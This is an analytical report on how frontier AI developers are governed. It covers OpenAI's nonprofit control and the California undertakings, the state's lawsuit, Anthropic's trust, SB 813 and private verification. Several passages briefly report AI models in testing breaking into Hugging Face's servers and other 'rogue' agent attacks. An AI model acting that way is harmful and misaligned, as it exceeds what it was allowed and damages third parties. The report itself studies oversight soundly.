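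OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California had influence over the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed the company to keep the nonprofit in charge.

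The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The business became a PBC called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that can elect directors.

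OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the detailed promises. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider "only the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is much stricter than the balancing required of an ordinary PBC's directors. Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost $2 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a disaster. Directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh the $2 billion against the risk, while OpenAI's directors may not count it as a loss to stockholders. They could still argue that the money serves the mission, because a company that falls behind has less influence over how AI develops. The memorandum doesn't rule out that argument or define "safety and security".

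The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. When OpenAI (2024) first set up a committee of this name, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations. Under the memorandum, the committee effectively has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and a separate contract between the company and the foundation must guarantee that right. It can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum mentions releases because a halt is easiest to define there. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, where the committee's power rests on its more general authority over model development.

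The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's board twice a year.

### Why the promises are hard to drop

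These undertakings combine private and public governance. OpenAI negotiated them and a private committee applies them, but a public officer can go to court if the company breaks them. Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI would therefore have to persuade an elected official to give up the public's protection, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI could drop their clause on artificial general intelligence once neither wanted it.

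The foundation's board may still choose to give up its Class N shares. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in the rights of those shares. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the plan. But the memorandum sets no fixed penalties and gives him no express veto, so he would have to persuade a court to stop the change.

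A public enforcer can also have its own interests. OpenAI's first promise in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

### The first year under the undertakings

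When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave the best evidence against this view in May 2026, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and he recalled no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony in its September review, found it encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not said when or why the committee intervened. A two-week delay to finish some tests would be much weaker evidence of the committee's independence than a long delay to a flagship product.

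The same review assesses each of 20 undertakings. The campaign rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, where it had found no sign of a breach but often no public confirmation of compliance either. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule, the resources the company gives the foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. The remaining four were mixed, uncertain or not yet due. Even well-informed critics could not establish a clear breach, and they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the undertakings.

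Their main worry is that the committee consists of part-time directors with no known staff of their own. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but the campaign could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures that led to the break-in.

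In early September, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to find a second, and on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and advises CAISI, the US government's testing centre, where he will take no part in model evaluations or anything related to OpenAI. The California text requires a "current" director to serve on the nonprofit board alone. That could have meant someone already on the board in 2025, but even hostile reviewers accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

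Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. The foundation presents his appointment as proof that it wants people who challenge prevailing assumptions. That is plausible, since a company that wanted a quiet director would probably not have chosen him. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board too, and so also owe duties to the company. If Christiano tried to restrain the company, he would need at least four of those nine to win a majority of the full board, even with Kolter's support.

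*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October, adds that several directors have money at stake. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI, and Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The undertakings require most of the company's directors to be independent, but the board itself decides which directors qualify.

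OpenAI had published no report on its mission by the September review, and none seems to have appeared since. Critics expected one around the end of October. The memorandum calls for a report "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI could argue that it is not late. The delay still matters because the report is the only undertaking designed to show the committee's work to the public rather than to two state offices.

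### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, no state had previously sued over the cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. He calls the Hugging Face break-in a predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety, and one of at least 80 incidents. He also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes his complaint as saying that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If so, his office had not obtained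 the information it wanted from a year of scheduled meetings.

According to news reports, the two legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53 or the 2025 undertakings. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on them. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as public safety. Bonta's choice is understandable because both claims concern what the company did and said, whereas to enforce the mission-only rule he would have to prove what directors were thinking.

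Public nuisance is the less predictable ground. Ten California cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state had extended nuisance law too far. OpenAI may also dispute how much an attack on a company's servers interfered with the rights of Californians.

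Bonta wants the court to impose financial penalties on OpenAI, order it to test and develop its models safely, and make it give up any profits from practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. The judge would have no agreed standard for deciding whether OpenAI was working safely, a problem auditors already have.

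OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new process for disclosing incidents, and said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office. His complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it is a weak defence because a hazard can be a nuisance even if competitors create it too.

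The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, so Bonta is suing the body that his own agreement relies on to supervise the company. Any penalty the foundation had to pay would come from charitable assets that he is responsible for protecting.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a PBC since its founding in 2021 and has no parent charity. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it does not run the company or approve individual models. Christiano was one of its first trustees, so he has now served on oversight bodies at both companies.

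Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose their own successors, and that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called the stockholders' power a failsafe in case the experiment with the trust went wrong. The company and certain long-standing stockholders could sue to enforce the trust's terms, but the public could not.

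Before the listing, the founders also gave themselves a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to stockholders. The share belongs to a company whose members are the seven co-founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them could decide those questions if a simple majority is enough. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust can therefore check the founders only while they or the employees accept it.

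According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share and those of the employees disappear. The trust would then be the strongest body in the company. thezvi doubts that it would use that power specifically for safety, because it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance. The directors it has chosen partly support his view, since they include Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

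| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | All | A majority |
| Its members | Eleven directors, nine of them also on the company's board | Five trustees without a financial stake |
| Rule for safety decisions | Only the mission counts | Directors balance profit, affected people and the public benefit |
| Power over a release | Its committee can halt it | Indirect, by replacing directors |
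| Who can reduce its power | Its own board, after notice to the attorney general | The founders and employees together |
| Public officer with an agreement to enforce | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | None |

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in almost every row. Its weakness is the overlap between the boards, which Anthropic's trust was designed to avoid.

### What a stock-market listing changes

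Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to prepare for its shares to start trading in November. OpenAI filed for a listing in June but now expects to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

Listing a company's shares makes it easier for investors to hold the company to account in court. They can sue if it misled them, including about safety tests, and its shares fall when the truth comes out. It also becomes far easier to sue over how a PBC balances competing interests. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, the low end of press estimates before the listing, a stockholder in the private company would have needed $30 billion worth of shares to bring such a suit. A stockholder in the listed company needs only $2 million worth. But these plaintiffs will often be angry about lost profits,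 and could just as well complain that the company was too cautious. Companies also protect themselves by disclosing long lists of risks. Anthropic's runs to about 94 pages and includes a catastrophe too costly to insure.

Anthropic's new investors can't outvote its founders, which limits their power to make the company put quarterly results before safety, the usual fear about public investors. Dario Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model within two weeks of the listing, which suggests that the investors have not changed its course so far. They could still put pressure on it by selling their shares. Many of the staff own shares, and a falling price would make it harder to recruit and to pay for computing power.

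A stock-market listing will test OpenAI's undertakings. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive it. If the listing plan materially reduced those rights, the foundation would have to consent and California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice. American exchanges normally require most directors to be independent, but they exempt a company if one holder has more than half the votes for its directors, as the foundation would. OpenAI has promised California a majority of independent directors even if it is exempt.

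### Developers under ordinary control

Most other frontier developers have nothing comparable. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Google's two founders together hold slightly more than half the votes at its parent, Alphabet. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because its founders did not want a single company to control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

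A controlling founder who cares about safety can stop a release quickly, without persuading trustees or a committee. But if a controlling founder does not care about safety, a safety committee can't restrain him for long, because he can replace the directors on it. The White House Accord's board committees have this weakness at every company where the chief executive also controls the shareholder vote. An attorney general also could not easily demand the OpenAI undertakings from Meta or xAI. Bonta and Jennings had that leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed them not to object to its restructuring.

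## Private regulators licensed by the state

A state can gain influence over an AI developer by licensing the private bodies that check it, even when the developer needs nothing from the state's attorney general. The developer then deals with a private regulator, which can operate only while the government allows it. California and Connecticut have passed laws based on this idea, and a bill in Congress would apply it nationally, but legislators have changed the original design considerably.

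### The regulatory-markets design

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and revised it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They argue that existing AI policy is weak because governments lack the technical skill to specify what a safe system must do, and the standards bodies they rely on have mostly produced procedures, such as those in ISO/IEC 42001. They add that these bodies make political choices, such as what counts as a biased algorithm, without answering to the public.

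Under the Hadfield and Clark design, the government sets the outcomes, private regulators work out how to achieve them, and every company in the field has to hire one of these regulators. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. To win and keep a licence, a private regulator has to show that its methods deliver the outcome. Its power over a company comes partly from their contract and partly from the government, which authorises it to collect fines or impose requirements.

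Companies can switch regulators, so regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on how much safety they demand, because the licence sets the same minimum for all. Hadfield and Clark hope this market will attract investors and engineers to build better tools for oversight, such as software that detects dangerous driving in the data from a fleet of cars. They doubt public agencies could take the financial risks needed to invent such tools.

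They apply the design to the danger that a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts licenses companies whose tests justify high confidence that the best available attacks on a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The experts initially use their own judgement of what "high confidence" means, and replace it with more precise measures as they learn more.

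The design is harder to apply in this example than to self-driving cars. A government can count car accidents every month and see which regulator's clients have too many, but it cannot count the attacks that good red-teaming prevented. Until the experts have reliable measures, they would have to judge the private regulators mainly by their methods, although the design is based on judging results.

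One advantage of private regulators is that they can hold licences in several countries. If Canada and Japan both license the same regulator, a company can hire it and sell in both countries, even if the two governments never agree on a common rule. Each government can still set its own outcomes and refuse a licence to a regulator it does not trust.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators may fail in an industry with only two or three companies, because each regulator needs several clients and a real risk of losing them. Frontier AI is close to that limit. With six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one could halve its income. Qualified regulators may also be scarce. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the licensing model,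 thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

### Ball's voluntary version

Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal in 2025, names *Regulatory Markets* as one of its main sources. The largest change he makes is that developers may opt in or stay out. Ball's scheme works as follows:

1. The legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
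2. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer that wants a certificate chooses a body, which checks its compliance and audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer receives a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability for those who meet set conditions. It covers all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing the developer's models.
4. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which means far more careless than an ordinary lapse.
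5. The private body can withdraw the certificate if the developer breaks its standards.
6. The commission regularly audits each private body and decides whether to renew its licence. It can revoke the licence of a body that was negligent, for instance because it ignored a client's violations.

If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the fraudster but normally not the developer. The safe harbor would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in. The developer would also still have duties under statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights laws.

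Ball would have the commission judge whether an applicant is technically able to certify developers, but would give it no broad power to make rules. This protects the private bodies from political interference but leaves them to decide how much safety is enough. He suggests lawmakers could set measurable targets later, when they have data on actual harm, whereas Hadfield and Clark would have the government set targets first.

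To keep the private bodies independent, Ball suggests requiring their staff to sell any shares they hold in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. He does not want to exclude such people completely, because few others understand frontier models well enough.

### The attraction of a lenient regulator

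A developer that can choose its regulator may prefer the least demanding one. The Senate Judiciary Committee raised this objection to California's bill, warning that private regulators competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. Ball's answer is that if the commission revokes a regulator's licence, all the companies it certified lose their safe harbor, including those that did nothing wrong. A developer that hires a lax regulator therefore risks losing its safe harbor because of another client's conduct.

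Suppose a year of safe harbor is worth 100 to a developer, and hiring a lax regulator raises the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points (these numbers are invented). The expected cost of hiring the lax regulator is then 10. A company that would save 15 from the looser requirements would still hire it, but one that would save only 6 would not. So the threat of losing safe harbor fails to deter the companies that find strict safety rules most expensive.

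The added risk depends on how many companies the lax regulator certifies and on what the commission does after a disaster. Suppose each of these companies has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that a stricter regulator would have prevented.

| Clients of the lax regulator | Chance of such a disaster | Chance that the commission then revokes the licence | Expected cost to each client | Who hires the lax regulator |
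|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10% | 100% | 10 | The company that saves 15 |
| Six | 26% | 100% | 26 | Neither company |
| Six | 26% | 20% | 5 | Both companies |

If the commission always revokes the licence, the deterrent is stronger when a regulator has more clients, because each company is exposed to the mistakes of more rivals. But the commission may be much less willing to revoke it when one regulator has certified the whole industry. Revocation would expose every leading developer to lawsuits at once, so they would all have a reason to lobby against it. Companies that expect the commission to back down are therefore safest with the regulator that everyone else uses.

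Ball does not say how long a company would have to wait for a new certificate. If it could get one from another regulator within three months, it would lose protection worth 25 instead of 100, and the cost of 10 in the first row would fall to 2.5. A compulsory waiting period would solve this, but it would also punish a careful company more harshly if its regulator failed.

Smaller penalties would be more credible. Hadfield and Clark would let government suspend a licence or attach conditions to it, such as a ban on taking new clients. They also suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market. If no regulator could certify more than two of six developers, the government could close one without removing the whole industry's protection. Ball chose a severe penalty so that the commission would use it only for serious misconduct, but that makes it useless against a regulator that is only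 somewhat lax.

A government could also change how private regulators earn money. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a market of AI companies and private regulators. It warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to how hard the regulators looked, and the regulators would gain little by improving their methods. It recommends paying regulators regularly and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found. The government would then have to find what they missed, so it would need some technical staff of its own.

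### What happened with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, are an example of private gatekeepers that companies choose and the state recognises. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began officially recognising certain agencies in 1975. Regulators used these agencies' ratings to decide how much capital some financial firms had to hold and which investments some funds could buy, so a high rating had commercial value even if investors doubted it. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch came to dominate the market.

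Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the securities. A bank packaging mortgages into a security could show it to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, a practice known as ratings shopping. A few banks arranged many of these deals, so an agency that annoyed one of them could lose a lot of business.

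The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it rated triple-A in 2006. The commission blamed bad computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the agencies' pursuit of market share, and the lack of meaningful public oversight.

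More competition did not solve the problem. In a 2011 study of corporate bonds, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. Other changes in the market may have contributed, but a race to higher quality would have produced the opposite result.

In 2013 John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang found that collateralised debt obligations, a type of complex security, defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them triple-A than when only one had. If the only problem had been that issuers picked the more lenient rating agency, the securities with two triple-A ratings should have been safer. The researchers also found that an agency would raise a rating above what its own model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. A private AI regulator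 could similarly publish strict standards but bend them for a client that threatened to leave. To detect this, the state would have to recheck some certified companies itself instead of only reading the regulator's standards.

Hadfield and Clark cite the rating agencies as a warning against governments neglecting oversight. They note that the law shielded the agencies from liability for mistakes and required no formal supervision. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC power to register and inspect them, but the SEC's rules took effect only in mid-2007, after the agencies had issued many of the worst ratings. Governments would check both Hadfield and Clark's private regulators and Ball's certifying bodies from the start, which is an improvement.

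The SEC did not revoke the official recognition of any of the three largest rating agencies after the crisis, which bears on Ball's threat of revocation. In 2015 it did bar S&P from rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year, over misconduct in 2011. This supports the case for partial suspensions, which a government can impose without shutting down a body that much of the market depends on.

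### SB 813, from immunity to evidence

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The March version let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. If one of these organisations had certified an AI model or application by the time of an accident, the certificate was a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

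This protection went much further than Ball's safe harbor. It covered reckless and grossly negligent companies, extended to harms other than misuse by other people, and protected companies that used an AI system as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but sends its cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The attorney general could later revoke the certifier's designation, but this would not help the family, because the certificate was valid at the time of the accident.

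In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove a lack of care anyway, so the presumption added fairly little protection. The incentive to seek certification had already shrunk a great deal.

By June 2026, California's SB 813 had no liability protection. The bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for best practice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Auditors with proven expertise could become independent verification organizations (IVOs) and assess systems against the stricter standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not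 know enough about AI in health care, finance, transport and all the other fields involved.

The legislature then dropped the commission as well, and the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final act. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and write procedures for suspending or removing them. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result.

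| | March 2025 | After the April 2025 amendments | July 2026 | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the private bodies | Attorney general | Attorney general | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| Who writes the safety standards | Each private body | Each private body, with minimum requirements for its plan from the attorney general | The commission | No single body; each IVO proposes its own metrics and methods |
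| Effect in a lawsuit | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct | Presumption of due care | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | No | No |

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards, so this wording changes little. It mainly stops a company from arguing that an audit settles the case.

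Injured people have gained most from the changes, because they keep their right to sue. The law also sets out what the agency must consider when it designates an IVO, including expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses. But developers have lost most of their reason to hire an IVO. Suppose a full safe harbor was worth 100 to a developer, while evidence of an audit lowers its expected liability by only 5. The developer would then refuse an audit that cost 10 unless its customers or another law demanded one. A 10% risk of losing the benefit would reduce its expected value by only 0.5, so Ball's threat would also have almost no effect.

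The agency's criteria could still be useful outside California. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and a company that has to hire an auditor may prefer one that another state has already examined.

Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill still under revision in December 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. This makes it closer to Hadfield and Clark's design than to Ball's. Fortune supported the bill in an August opinion piece, arguing that aircraft makers and drug companies do not have the final say on their own products either.

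AI Frontiers favors compulsory liability insurance over these schemes, objecting that developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs. The same arrangement distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. SB 813's ban on payments that depend on the result does not remove this problem, because an IVO that writes a harsh report can still lose the client the next year.

### Should certification replace liability?

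Trial lawyers, child-safety advocates and consumer groups opposed immunity because they wanted to preserve the right to sue. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed the same version of SB 813 because they found its terms vague and thought it gave industry too small a role. The two business groups' opposition suggests that Ball's scheme might struggle to attract developers, who must want the protection enough to opt in, although both groups also represent many companies that are not frontier developers.

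The Reason Foundation, a free-market organisation, gave the bill cautious support. Its *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that voluntary certification could reward early action and make the law more predictable without heavy-handed rules. It also warns that bodies meant to be voluntary could acquire coercive powers, which might conflict with constitutional limits on delegation.

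Ball argues that ordinary tort law is a poor fit for frontier developers because AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and a fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. He imagines a world of apes in which one person finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If whoever sold the water had to pay for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody could stay in business. He says almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable, so the usual legal limits on liability might not protect its developer.

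Negligence law is less severe than this comparison suggests, because it makes developers liable only if they fail to take reasonable care, not for every foreseeable misuse. A developer that runs its own model can also scan requests and suspend accounts, which gives it far more control over misuse than a phone company has over what callers say. The comparison works better for open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor use. Ball fears that courts would always find that a closed model could have been safer.

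He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise in AI could end up writing its first safety standards, in whatever order lawsuits happened to arrive. Claimants would tend to sue the richest company instead of the one most responsible for the harm, and a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. The Consumer Attorneys answer that courts routinely decide whether a defendant took enough care. They add that a company that followed good private standards can already cite that in its defence, so immunity would matter most where the standards were inadequate. They are largely right, but a careful company may still spend years and a lot of money in court before it wins.

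The Senate Judiciary Committee was mainly concerned with what companies would do after certification. Suppose a certified developer learns, a month after its yearly audit, of a new safeguard that costs $2 million and would prevent $5 million of expected harm to other people. Without a safe harbor, the risk of a negligence claim gives the developer a reason to adopt the safeguard immediately. A safe harbor would let it wait until its regulator asks, because the delay would probably not count as gross negligence. Ball expects private regulators to use AI to monitor companies much more closely, so they might ask sooner, but this again depends on companies not flocking to the most lenient regulator.

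Victims who lose the right to sue certified developers would also need another source of compensation. Ball cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the federal vaccine injury programme. But that programme has a fund that compensates people whether or not anyone was careless, and Ball's proposal has no such fund. If the fraudster in the earlier example has spent the money, the victim gets nothing. A levy on certified developers could finance a similar fund, which would make the loss of the right to sue easier to justify.

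Ball offers weaker versions of his safe harbor. It could apply only to incidents below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. A presumption could also replace the safe harbor in every case, although he expects that some developers would then choose not to participate. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* reports that Fathom now also proposes a rebuttable presumption, under which verified systems are presumed to have met a heightened standard of care.

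In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026), the nonprofit Fathom also argued that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers, though it would gain influence if it became a licensed verifier. The division between compulsory and voluntary verification is sensible, because a legislature that requires developers to undergo verification does not need to offer them immunity in exchange. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification, so for catastrophic risks a government might do better to assign the verifier than to let developers choose one.

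## Is private governance as reliable as public regulation?

California and Connecticut are assuming that private verifiers can do part of a regulator's work. A governance arrangement is reliable if companies keep their safeguards even when those become expensive, and if outsiders find out quickly when a company drops one. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of private and public governance for frontier AI, so the best evidence comes from two older industries and from the incidents of summer 2026.

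### The case for private governance

Supporters of private governance make four claims:

1. Private bodies can change their rules faster than legislatures and agencies can.
2. Companies and the specialists they hire know more about the technology than officials do.
3. Several private bodies can try different methods at once, and others can copy what works.
4. Companies have reasons of their own to comply, such as reputation, customers and insurance.

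Frontier AI changes faster than most laws. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year, and expects a capability that is expensive now to cost a tenth as much within a year. He notes that many legal thresholds were written before developers began training models to reason at length, and would have missed such models. But a company can loosen its own rules as quickly as it can tighten them. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause. A company can also neglect its rules, as OpenAI did. When it first rated a model Critical, its framework was 17 months old and still listed no safeguards for models with that rating.

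Developers also know more than officials, but a company can know of a danger and do nothing about it. Governments can hire specialists too. For example, the US government's testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI then repaired. Ball wants several private bodies to compete using different methods, but nobody can tell which method works best if each body measures safety in its own way. AI developers have no agreed unit of safety comparable to the pounds in which chemical companies can report their emissions.

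The claim that companies have reasons to comply matters most, because even a good rule achieves nothing if companies ignore it. The American chemical industry tested this claim on a large scale.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that its members had to adopt. For instance, the practices required companies to reduce waste but did not say by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves every year, and a decade later the association had never expelled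 one for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, counting a pound of the most toxic chemicals as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared that prediction with its reported emissions.

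Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. Once the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that stricter test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but progress sped up mainly among companies outside the programme.

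Accidents followed a different pattern. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because companies choose whether to join the programme, a simple comparison could confuse its effect with existing differences between members and non-members. They addressed this by using regulatory pressure over pollution, which made a company more likely to join but should not have affected its accidents directly. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still saved about $180 million a year.

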